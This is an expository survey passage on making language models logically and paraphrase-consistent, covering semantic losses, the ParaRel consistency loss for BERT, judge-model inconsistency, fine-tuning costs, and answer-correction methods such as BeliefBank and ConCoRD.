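The loss is zero when π₁ is 0 or π₂ is 1, since neither case can produce a contradiction. With π₁ at 0.9 and π₂ at 0.3, it is about 2.70. The first term lowers the model's confidence in "white", and the second raises its confidence in "no".

This requires knowing which answers imply which others, and most datasets don't record that. For Introspect, a set of everyday pictures with main questions and simpler sub-questions, Tascon-Morales and colleagues labelled 2,000 pairs by hand and trained a BERT model to label the rest, which it did with 78.67% accuracy. A second dataset, of retinal scans for diagnosing an eye disease, already included the implications.

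On Introspect, the loss raised the consistency of LXMERT, a transformer model for pictures and text, from 76.24% to 78.75%, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. On the retinal scans, with a different base model, consistency rose from 89.95% to 95.78% and accuracy from 81.15% to 83.59%. An earlier penalty, which simply assumes that one question entails the other, did nearly as well on the scans, with 94.20% consistency and 83.49% accuracy. The differences are within the variation between runs.

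The researchers also tried correcting LXMERT's answers after it had given them. Flipping the second answer in every inconsistent pair raised consistency to 87.56%, well above the trained model's, but cut accuracy to 65.82%, because the flipped answer was often the correct one. A heavy penalty had a similar but milder effect. As its weight λ grew, consistency kept rising but accuracy began to fall.

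### The semantic loss for generative models

The penalties that Li and colleagues derived depend on how a rule is worded. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a daffodil is a flower and 0.3 that it is mortal, the penalty for the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal" is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. The contrapositive, "if a daffodil is not mortal, then it is not a flower", means the same thing, but its penalty is log(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95.

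Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, had already proposed a loss that avoids this. It is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the true/false combinations that satisfy the rule. The only combination that breaks the daffodil rule is that a daffodil is a flower but not mortal. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the other combinations total 0.37 and the loss is −log 0.37, or about 0.99, under either wording.

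In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) used this loss to fine-tune generative models. They asked the model questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and took the probability that its next word was "yes", which limits the method to yes/no questions. The number of true/false combinations doubles with each fact in a rule, so a program first compiles the rule into a compact form that makes the sum quick to compute.

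Their first test used Macaw and BeliefBank, a collection of facts and implications about animals and other things. They trained on facts that appear as conditions in the implications, and tested on other entities. Before this training, Macaw's answers satisfied 83% of the implications whose conditions it labelled true. Ordinary fine-tuning on the training facts lowered this to 72%, partly because about nine in ten of those facts were labelled false and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The semantic loss raised the figure to 99%.

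That comparison favours the semantic loss, which had access to the rules. When a rule's condition is known to be true, only one combination of answers satisfies the rule, and the loss becomes −log p₁ − log p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct answers about the condition and the conclusion. This is the ordinary loss on two labelled facts, with the second label taken from the rule, so in this setting the method is equivalent to data augmentation with implied facts. Ordinary fine-tuning caught up, reaching 98%, once it had three quarters of the facts, including the conclusions.

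A second test, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, shows that training a model to follow one rule can do little to make it follow another. "Reverse implication" in the table is the contrapositive, asked in words. The last three columns give the share of cases in which the model's own answers obeyed each rule.

| Training of LLaMA-2-7B | Factual F1 | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
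|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Semantic loss, negation only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Semantic loss, implication only | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Semantic loss, both rules | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training on implication alone, the model was almost perfect on implication and on the facts, but it gave incompatible answers to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Training on negation alone made the model worse at implication. Combining the rules gave the best average score, but lower scores on facts and implication than training on implication alone.

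Even the combined training carried over only partly to new material. Calanzone and colleagues trained the model on rules about six broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower ones. Scores rose from 0.63 to 0.80 for implication and from 0.26 to 0.42 for negation, but fell from 0.84 to 0.59 for reverse implication. They report no harm to fluency, although in the BeliefBank test the combined training raised LLaMA-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 52.3 to 62.2.

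### Who supplies the rules

Calanzone and colleagues assume the rules are correct and warn that training on wrong ones can damage both consistency and fluency. Someone has to write those rules, or at least label enough examples for a model to predict them. Later researchers had language models do more of this work, including generating the implications they were trained on.

Adding a correct rule to the loss may still improve predictions only slightly. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) had language models write the logical formulas for 18 prediction tasks, such as sudoku. Even when a formula matched the correct one, adding the semantic loss changed the average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by no more than about 0.02. The gains were concentrated in the most constrained tasks, such as sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15. On the other tasks, the network had probably already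 learned from the ordinary loss to avoid most invalid combinations.

Many of the rules developers want chat models to follow are harder to formalise because they are written in ordinary language. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of them, the models acting as judges gave conflicting judgements in more than half of the scenarios. A logical penalty that links one judgement to another cannot settle what a vague rule means.

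Judge models can also contradict themselves. A response that breaks one rule on a list also breaks the list as a whole, but *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) showed that models' judgments often violate this implication. In one case, an AI response told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only a rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that the response broke that rule, but it found no violation when given all 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, including that one.

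In every model tested, the inconsistency grew as the list got longer, and the judges almost always became more lenient. Liao and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, since developers often reward models for following one rule at a time. Optimizing for consistency alone would be a poor fix, because a judge could be consistent by never finding a violation. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but training a judge model further and rewriting the rules more clearly both improved consistency.

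## The paraphrase consistency loss for BERT, 2021

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating invariance, the rule that paraphrases should get the same answer. Like Li and colleagues' penalties for natural language inference, it compares the model's predictions with each other, not with the right answer. In a 2025 survey of the field, Novikova and colleagues found "surprisingly few approaches" that make language models more consistent and listed this loss among them.

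Most earlier researchers had trained models for a single task, such as answering questions about pictures. Elazar and colleagues worked on the pretrained model itself, because they expected its inconsistencies to reappear in any system fine-tuned from it. If so, one round of consistency training might replace separate fixes for each task.

### Building ParaRel

To measure the problem, Elazar and colleagues needed many facts, each in several wordings. They started from LAMA, a test of factual knowledge introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). LAMA turns facts into statements with a blank for the model to fill, but it has only one pattern for each relation, such as "X was born in Y". So the researchers added correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both X and Y, and wrote more patterns themselves. Two other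 experts corrected the patterns and dropped any they could not agree on.

The result, ParaRel, has 328 patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation and an average of 8.63. To check the paraphrases, graduate students judged 156 pairs of patterns from ParaRel, mixed with 61 pairs that were not paraphrases. Their judgements matched the researchers' for 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the other pairs.

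The facts come from T-REx, a dataset that links entries in a knowledge base to Wikipedia text. The researchers kept only the facts whose answer is a single token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary of every model they tested, which left 26,813. Seven of the relations allow several right answers. For example, Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model can give different answers to different wordings of the question without being inconsistent. The consistency results therefore cover only the other 31 relations.

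A masked model can also fill a blank sensibly without stating a fact. For example, "tv" is grammatical after "originally aired on" but doesn't name a network. Elazar and colleagues therefore restricted the choice to the answers that occur in the data for that relation. For birthplaces, the model picks the most probable word from a list that includes Paris, London and Tokyo. The restriction makes agreement easier, so the scores would probably be lower without it.

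### How often the models agreed with themselves

BERT-large, the most consistent of the seven models, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. ALBERT-base, the least consistent, did so in 49.8%. Results varied greatly by relation. BERT-large scored 92% on which country a city is the capital of, but 44% on who owns a company or product. These are older masked models, so the 61.1% is weak evidence about today's systems, although Faghih and colleagues found that newer generative models still change their answers when the wording changes.

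BERT-large often answered correctly with some patterns but not others. At least one pattern retrieved the right answer for 65.7% of the facts, but only 29.5% of the facts were answered correctly with every pattern. The original LAMA pattern retrieved the right answer for 48.1%. The model gave the same answer for only 78.7% of pairs even when the two patterns shared their main words and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order.

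More training text did not guarantee more consistency. RoBERTa-large, which was trained on far more text than BERT, scored 56.3%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia made up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's, and that the extra text may have contradicted some of the facts or caused the model to forget them.

Some of the measured inconsistency comes from ParaRel itself. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found facts that appear twice with different answers, such as a games console attributed to both Sony and Nintendo. They removed these duplicates and one relation, then retested BERT. The scores changed little, at 58% for BERT-base and 60% for BERT-large.

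Other faults remain in the cleaned version. The candidate birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model can give two compatible answers and still count as inconsistent. Some patterns also produce awkward English, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues found that both faults affected the consistency of every model they tested. ParaRel therefore measures sensitivity to awkward wording as well as contradiction between natural paraphrases.

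### From matching answers to matching distributions

The obvious training goal is for the model's top answer to be the same under every wording. Let sₙ(i) be the score that the model gives to candidate i under pattern n. For two patterns n and m, the goal is

argmaxᵢ sₙ(i) = argmaxⱼ sₘ(j)

where argmax picks the candidate with the highest score. Training by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss, cannot use this condition directly, because the slope is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the point where the top answer switches.

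Elazar and colleagues instead required the probabilities behind the answers to match. The softmax function turns the scores of the k candidates into a probability distribution:

Qₙ(i) = exp(sₙ(i)) / Σⱼ exp(sₙ(j))

Because the sum covers only the candidates, the loss leaves most of the vocabulary alone, which the researchers hoped would help to preserve the model's other abilities. The consistency loss for one fact adds up the two-way KL divergence for every pair of patterns:

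L_c = Σₙ<ₘ [ KL(Qₙ ‖ Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ ‖ Qₙ) ]

With nine patterns, the sum covers 36 pairs and is zero only if all nine distributions are identical.

This sum doesn't depend on which answer is correct. BERT-large, for example, named Nissan as the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss under one wording and Renault under two others. Training on the consistency loss alone could remove this conflict by making the model answer Renault every time.

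The complete loss adds the objective that BERT's developers used in pretraining, masked language modelling. It hides words in a text and penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the hidden word:

L = λL_c + L_MLM

For the second term, Elazar and colleagues tried both Wikipedia text and the ParaRel patterns for the relations used in training, and the patterns worked better. If the patterns contain the true answers, as in "Seinfeld premiered on NBC", this term also trains the model on facts in several wordings, which is a form of data augmentation.

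### A worked example

Suppose that the candidates for Seinfeld's network are NBC, ABC and CBS. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after "originally aired on" (P), and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 after "premiered on" (Q). With natural logarithms,

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.3) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.208

The other direction gives the same value because the two distributions mirror each other, so the loss for the pair is about 0.416. If training moves Q slightly, to 0.31, 0.59 and 0.1, Q's top answer is still ABC, but the loss falls to about 0.388. The loss therefore provides a gradual training signal that a comparison of top answers would not.

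The loss and the consistency score can still conflict, as in the second and third rows of the table. All probabilities are for NBC, ABC and CBS, in that order.

| After "originally aired on" | After "premiered on" | Top answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | NBC and ABC | 0.416 |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | NBC and ABC | 0.0018 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | NBC and NBC | 0.998 |

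In the second row, the distributions are almost the same and the loss is close to zero, but the model still gives a different network for each wording. ParaRel's measure therefore counts this pair as inconsistent, as it does the first. In the third row, the model answers NBC both times, but the loss is more than twice as large as in the first row because the model is much less confident under one wording.

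The consistency loss also gives a weaker training signal as the distributions approach each other. Between the first and second rows, the gap in NBC's probability shrinks by a factor of 15, from 0.30 to 0.02, while the loss shrinks by a factor of more than 200. The consistency loss therefore does little to break a near tie, but the masked-language loss can break it if the training text contains the answer. When NBC has a probability of 0.44, −log p is still about 0.82, so training continues to raise NBC's probability under both wordings until it is clearly ahead.

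### Training on three relations

Elazar and colleagues wanted a method that needed little supervision, so they trained on only three relations: the original language of a work, what something is named after, and the network that first broadcast a programme. They picked these at random from the relations that do not involve places, because many of ParaRel's relations do, and training on one of those could have given the model an unfair advantage on the others.

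They used three more relations to choose the settings and tested on the remaining 25. To save computing time, they trained BERT-base, the smaller version of the model. Each batch contained eight facts from the same relation. They tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the weight λ, trained for three passes over the data, and kept the version with the highest consistent accuracy on the three validation relations.

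On the 25 test relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%, and consistent accuracy from 27.3% to 33.2%. Accuracy counts only LAMA's original wording. All the improvements over the original BERT-base were statistically significant (p well below 0.01).

The training included no patterns for the test relations, so the model cannot have improved by memorising their paraphrases. Training on patterns about the broadcasting of television programmes also made its answers more consistent on other subjects, such as who owns a company. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than most of the 2019 experiments provided, because models in those experiments improved mainly on questions from the same templates as their training data. However, the test and training patterns have the same general form, a short statement with one missing name.

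After training, the model still contradicted itself on 36% of the pairs, and it failed under at least one wording for about two thirds of the facts.

### How much the consistency loss contributed

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Elazar and colleagues repeated the training with one part removed at a time. All figures are averages over the 25 test relations.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
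|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 24.4% | 100.0% | 24.4% |
| BERT-base, no further training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Masked-language loss only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Both losses, consistency over the whole vocabulary | 46.5% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Both losses, consistency over the candidates | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Training on the patterns without the consistency loss raised consistency to 60.9%, which accounts for 2.7 of the total 5.8-point gain. It also accounts for 1.3 of the 1.8 points gained in accuracy and 3.6 of the 5.9 points gained in consistent accuracy. Elazar and colleagues attribute the rise in consistent accuracy to the model's improved consistency, but their comparison suggests that most of that rise would have happened without the new loss.

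The loss itself added 3.1 points of consistency, 0.5 of accuracy and 2.3 of consistent accuracy. It is uncertain whether these smaller differences are reliable, because the significance test compared the full method only with the original BERT-base, not with the version trained on the patterns alone. The published standard deviations, of more than 20 points, measure variation between relations, not between training runs.

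Most of the loss's contribution also depended on restricting it to the candidate answers. When it covered the whole vocabulary, consistency was only 1.1 points higher than with the patterns alone, and consistent accuracy only 0.2 points higher. One likely reason is that the test also uses only the candidates, so much of a loss over the whole vocabulary comes from words that cannot affect the score.

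Without the masked-language loss, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% that always giving the most common answer would achieve. The model had not collapsed completely, since it still gave different answers for about a fifth of the paraphrase pairs, but most of its consistent answers were now wrong. Elazar and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge during further training, and they think the masked-language loss prevents it.

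Dividing consistent accuracy by accuracy gives the share of facts that a model gets right under every wording, out of those it gets right under LAMA's wording. This helps distinguish real improvement from mere agreement on wrong answers. The share is about 60% for the original BERT-base, 66% after training on the patterns alone, and 70% with both losses. With the consistency loss alone, it drops to 54%, the lowest of the four, even though that model has by far the highest consistency score.

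The experiment does not show whether the consistency loss can work without known answers. In principle, the loss needs only subjects, patterns and a list of candidates. But the version that used nothing else failed, and the successful version also trained on statements about the same facts. The Wikipedia option might have preserved BERT's knowledge without teaching it the facts in the patterns, which would have made it a useful comparison, but the researchers report only that it did less well.

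Training on known answers can make a model much more consistent without a consistency loss. In *P-Adapters*, Newman, Choubey and Rajani (2021) left BERT's weights unchanged and trained a small network to adjust each prompt so that different wordings led to the same correct answer. This raised consistency by 36 to 50 percentage points. However, they trained and tested on the same relations, so their task was easier than the one Elazar and colleagues set.

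### No improvement on SQuAD

Elazar and colleagues wanted their more consistent BERT to improve the systems that developers build from it. To test this, they fine-tuned it on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and compared it with an ordinary BERT on SQuAD's own questions and on paraphrased versions. The two models performed about equally on both sets of questions.

The paraphrased questions came from *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019), which presents two sets. For one set, a neural network generated 1,062 slightly reworded questions, and human annotators checked them. In one case, changing "What was happening to subscriber numbers" to "What was going on with subscriber numbers" changed a model's answer from "flattened" to "growth". The F1 score of an ordinary BERT fell from 90.8 to 87.6 on this set.

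The other set has 56 questions that Gan and Ng rewrote by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the paragraph. One original question asked in what year Doctor Who began "being shown in HDTV", and the answer was 2009. The rewritten question asked since what year it had "been televised in HDTV". The paragraph says that episodes "have been televised since 1963", and the model answered 1963. BERT's F1 score fell from 89.3 to 63.2 on this set.

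Several things could explain the lack of improvement. The slight rewordings lowered BERT's score by only about three points, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. The hand-written questions exploit the model's tendency to match words between question and paragraph, whereas ParaRel has no paragraphs and tests facts stored in the model. Fine-tuning on SQuAD may also have undone some of the earlier training, since it updated the model on about 100,000 questions with no penalty for inconsistency.

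Whatever the cause, the result weakens the practical case for the method. Elazar and colleagues say more research is needed to show whether consistent pretrained models help with later tasks. Gan and Ng had already improved performance on both of their sets more directly by adding automatically paraphrased questions to the SQuAD training data and retraining the models.

### Larger models, other languages and longer answers

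Elazar and colleagues applied the loss only to BERT-base, so their experiment does not show whether it would help a larger model as much. Size alone improves consistency somewhat. Hagström and colleagues measured 67% consistency for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 71% for the 65-billion-parameter version. A larger model might have less to gain from the loss, or it might generalise better from training on three relations. Elazar and colleagues tested neither possibility and did not try training on more relations.

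ParaRel is also entirely in English. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, extended the test to 45 other languages and found two multilingual models even less consistent in those than in English. The BERT experiment doesn't show whether training on English paraphrases would help in another language.

A more basic difficulty with generative models is that the loss needs a short list of one-token answers, which a chat model writing a paragraph does not have. Comparing two long answers token by token would penalise differences in style as well as contradictions.

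The loss is easier to apply to a generative model when the answer must be "yes" or "no", because the probabilities of those two words can replace the candidate list. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used the same two-sided divergence on a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. When they trained the model only for agreement between paraphrases, it answered "yes" to every question, and they had to add a loss based on the correct answers to prevent this.

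## The cost of retraining very large models, and the alternative of correcting answers

BERT-base, the model that Elazar and colleagues trained, has about 110 million weights. Much larger models already existed, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion. In 2022 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that specialised losses and data augmentation both require "expensive fine-tuning which might be impractical for many practitioners" when the model is very large. They instead left the model unchanged and corrected its answers afterwards.

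Mitchell and colleagues hedged this claim, gave no figures for it, and didn't say what makes the fine-tuning expensive. Their experiments used models with at most about 3 billion weights. A year earlier, in *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) had objected to fine-tuning because training data are expensive and because training can harm a model's performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning also needs memory and computation, which don't grow in the same way. This section's estimates of both are original rough calculations, checked against published measurements where possible.

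### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. For each weight, training computes a gradient, which indicates how a change in that weight would affect the loss. Adam, the most widely used method of updating weights, also keeps a running average of each gradient and another of its square. In a common set-up, each weight takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient;
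- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight;
- 8 bytes for the two running averages.

This comes to about 1.8 GB for BERT-base, which fits on an ordinary gaming computer's graphics card, and 2.8 TB for a model with 175 billion weights. The large GPUs of 2022 (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training) had 80 GB of memory each, so 2.8 TB would fill 35 of them before they processed any text.

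Published figures are somewhat lower, probably because set-ups store numbers at different precisions. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, reported 1.2 TB for fine-tuning GPT-3, or about 7 bytes per weight. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reported more than 780 GB for a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, or 12 bytes per weight. Even at 7 bytes per weight, fine-tuning GPT-3 would need 15 GPUs.

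Researchers could already split the memory needed for training across many GPUs before Mitchell and colleagues wrote. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, removed the duplicate data that GPUs usually keep when they train a model together, and trained models with over 100 billion weights on 400 GPUs. Full fine-tuning of a very large model was therefore practical for an organisation with that much hardware, though few university groups had it.

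A consistency loss needs somewhat more memory than this. Data augmentation can process one phrasing at a time and add up the gradients, but a loss that compares eight phrasings needs all eight outputs, and training has to keep the intermediate values behind each output in memory until it has computed the loss. Dettmers and colleagues measured part of this extra memory for a 7-billion-weight model and found that the gradients passed back between layers took up 567 MB for a single sequence of text. Eight sequences would take about 4.5 GB, nearly as much as the model itself, which took up 5 GB in compressed form.

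Gradient checkpointing, a standard remedy, stores only some of the intermediate values and recalculates the rest. It cut the 567 MB to an average of 18 MB per sequence, or about 144 MB for eight. Another option is to compare phrasings two at a time and treat one output as a fixed target, so that only the other needs gradients. Africa and Mani (2026) did this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* for two of the methods they tested. Comparing phrasings adds to the memory needed, but the size of the model affects it much more.

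### Computation

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token: two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 questions in eight phrasings each, and that each phrasing, with its answer, is 100 tokens long. That makes 8 million tokens. One pass over them with a 70-billion-weight model takes

6 × 70 billion × 8 million ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

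A recent data-centre GPU can sustain about 400 trillion operations per second, so one GPU could do this work in a little over two hours, if the model fits in its memory. Older hardware is slower but still manageable. Rajbhandari and colleagues reached 15,000 trillion operations per second on 400 GPUs, or 37.5 trillion on each, and at that rate one GPU would need about 25 hours.

A measurement by Hu and colleagues leads to almost the same estimate. When they fine-tuned all 175 billion weights of GPT-3, each GPU processed 32.5 tokens per second. At that rate, 8 million tokens would take 68 GPU-hours. A model with 70 billion weights would take 27 GPU-hours if the time is proportional to the model's size.

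The computation needed to train with a consistency loss grows in proportion to the number of phrasings. Eight phrasings form 28 pairs, but the model processes each phrasing only once, and comparing the resulting distributions takes little computation when the list of candidate answers is short. Training with a consistency loss therefore takes about as much computation as data augmentation with the same phrasings.

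However, one run is rarely enough. A search like Elazar and colleagues', with three values of λ and three passes for each, would take nine times the computation, or about 21 hours on the recent GPU for the 70-billion-weight model. Someone also has to write or generate the phrasings, check that they mean the same thing, and test whether training has damaged the model's other abilities.

Still, these are modest amounts of computation. In 2022 the harder problems were fitting the model into memory and getting access to its weights. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's weights, so nobody outside the company could train it on their own machines. A fine-tuning service can let customers train a model without having its weights, but if it accepts only example questions and answers, they can use data augmentation but can't add a new loss.

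### Correcting answers with stored rules

The simplest way to avoid these costs is to repair contradictions after the model has answered. BeliefBank was built to do this, and Calanzone and colleagues later used its facts and rules for training. Kassner and colleagues asked Macaw yes/no questions about animals and plants, and stored each answer with Macaw's confidence in it. They also gave the system weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail".

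A program called a MaxSAT solver then selects which answers to change. Given a set of weighted conditions that cannot all hold, it searches for the true/false values that violate the least total weight. Macaw's answers are also conditions, so the solver flips an answer only if the rules against it outweigh Macaw's confidence. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

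The system can also give Macaw earlier answers as context for a new question. For example, Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the question came with the statement that swallows are not fish.

Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of true statements to which Macaw answered "yes". Most of the statements were false, so a system that always answered "no" would have scored well on plain accuracy. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. Reminders alone raised F1 to 79.5%, and the solver and reminders together raised it to 86.6%.

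Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the researchers built the test. For each of the 85 animals and plants, they labelled a few starting facts by hand and used the rules to derive the rest from those. A solver that enforces the same rules will tend to move answers towards the derived labels.

The rules were also laborious to collect. Kassner and colleagues took 2,612 of them from databases of common-sense knowledge and word meanings, and checked many by hand. Even so, the solver replaced a correct answer with "a rat is a cat". Rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules based on such traits together outweighed a strong one. A stored collection also does not cover questions that nobody foresaw when compiling it.

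### ConCoRD

Mitchell and colleagues kept the solver but replaced the stored rules with the judgements of a natural language inference model. Their method, ConCoRD (Consistency Correction through Relation Detection), takes a batch of questions and works in four steps:

1. The question-answering model proposes one or more candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A small language model turns each question and candidate into a statement, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia."
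3. The inference model compares statements from different questions and estimates whether one entails the other, contradicts it, or means the same.
4. A MaxSAT solver chooses one answer to each question so that the whole set scores as high as possible.

The score is a product in which an answer with probability p contributes a factor of p/(1 − p), so probable answers raise the score. Each relation that the chosen answers violate multiplies the score by 1 − q, where q is the inference model's confidence in the relation.

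In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the model's most probable answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose that for Afghanistan it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.6 and Kabul 0.4, and for Georgia it gives Tbilisi 0.8 and Atlanta 0.2. The inference model assigns a 90% probability to the claim that Tbilisi cannot be the capital of both.

| Afghanistan | Georgia | Score |
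|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.60 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 4 = 2.67 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.38 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17 |

The solver picks Kabul and Tbilisi, which are both correct. The model's confidence was higher for its answer about Georgia, so the solver changed the answer about Afghanistan. If the inference model had given the contradiction a probability of only 50%, the first row would have scored 3.0 and the solver would have kept the error.

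Two settings control the balance between the question-answering model and the inference model. One sets their relative weight, and the other discards relations that the inference model is unsure of. Mitchell and colleagues also adjusted the score so that a statement isn't rejected over a few false implications when its others are true. Without this adjustment, F1 for the larger of their two Macaw models on the BeliefBank questions would have been 0.886 instead of 0.931.

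They tested ConCoRD on those questions and on the logical questions in ConVQA, Ray and colleagues' set of questions about pictures. ViLT and LXMERT both answer questions about pictures. For ConVQA, the consistency columns show the share of question sets in which every answer was right.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy with ConCoRD | Consistency before | Consistency with ConCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
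| Macaw-Large, BeliefBank | 0.831 (F1) | 0.914 (F1) | 0.835 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-3B, BeliefBank | 0.855 (F1) | 0.931 (F1) | 0.871 | 0.947 |
| LXMERT, ConVQA | 65.6% | 70.6% | 36.0% | 40.9% |
| ViLT, ConVQA | 78.4% | 80.4% | 48.9% | 54.8% |

ConCoRD raised accuracy as well as consistency in every row, which few earlier training methods had done by more than a point or two. It also reached a higher F1 with estimated relations than with BeliefBank's own rules. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the solver those rules instead, Macaw-Large's F1 was only 0.862, although its consistency was slightly higher, at 0.934. The lower F1 is surprising because the rules had produced most of the labels. The researchers suggest that estimating relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than adhering strictly to fixed rules.

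Many of ConCoRD's corrections were wrong. With Macaw-3B, it improved 723 answers and made 277 worse. With LXMERT, it improved 576 and made 238 worse, so nearly three in ten of these changes were harmful in both cases. This can happen when the model is very confident in a wrong answer, because the solver may then change a correct answer to agree with it.

ConCoRD also cannot supply an answer that the model did not produce. LXMERT's two most probable answers included the right one for 82.4% of the ConVQA questions. Choosing the right answer every time it was there would have raised accuracy by 16.8 points, while ConCoRD raised it by 5.

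### Paying at every query

Training takes a lot of compute, but only once, and the trained model then takes no more compute to run than before. ConCoRD adds computation every time the model answers, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. The solver is a small part of this, taking less than 4 milliseconds per question on BeliefBank and less than 1 millisecond on ConVQA. The inference model needs more computation because the number of comparisons it makes grows with the square of the number of questions.

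Ten questions with two candidate answers each give 180 pairs of statements, or 360 comparisons if the inference model reads each pair in both orders. RoBERTa-large, one of the inference models used, has 355 million weights. If each pair is 40 tokens long, the comparisons take about 10¹³ operations. That is more than a 3-billion-weight model would use to process ten 100-token questions, but only about 7% of what a 70-billion-weight model would use. With a hundred questions in the batch, the comparisons take about 80% as many operations as the 70-billion-weight model would use to process the questions.

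ConCoRD therefore takes relatively little compute for the very large models that motivated it, provided that related questions arrive together. They did in the main experiments, where the tests group questions about the same animal or picture. Chatbot users often ask one question at a time, which leaves the system no other answers to compare unless it generates related questions itself.

Processing a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so one training pass over 80,000 phrasings takes as much computation as processing 240,000 questions of the same length. If the system processed nine related questions for each one from a user, the extra computation would reach that amount after about 27,000 users' questions. One training pass would therefore take less computation than correcting answers for a popular service, which would quickly pass that number, but more for a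 researcher with a test of 5,000 questions.

One way to use less compute on a single question is to compare its candidate answers with a retrieved sentence that the solver must treat as true. Mitchell and colleagues tried this on questions people had typed into Google, using a sentence from the document that contained the answer. F1, which here measures overlap with the correct wording, rose from 0.332 to 0.351 for their largest model. This method can add new information without retraining, but the gain was small given that the sentence contained information about the answer.

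ConCoRD also requires preparation. The small model that writes the statements needed about 40 minutes of training on one consumer GPU. The balance between the answering model and the inference model had to be tuned separately for each task, using questions with known answers, and this tuning took up to about three hours for each inference model. No single inference model was best on every task.

### Training a small part of the model

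The memory problem already had a partial solution when Mitchell and colleagues wrote. In 2021 Hu and colleagues had introduced LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to some of them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W to produce an output h. LoRA changes this to

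h = Wx + BAx

where A and B are new matrices and only these are trained. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA is then the same size as W, but r, the rank, can be very small.

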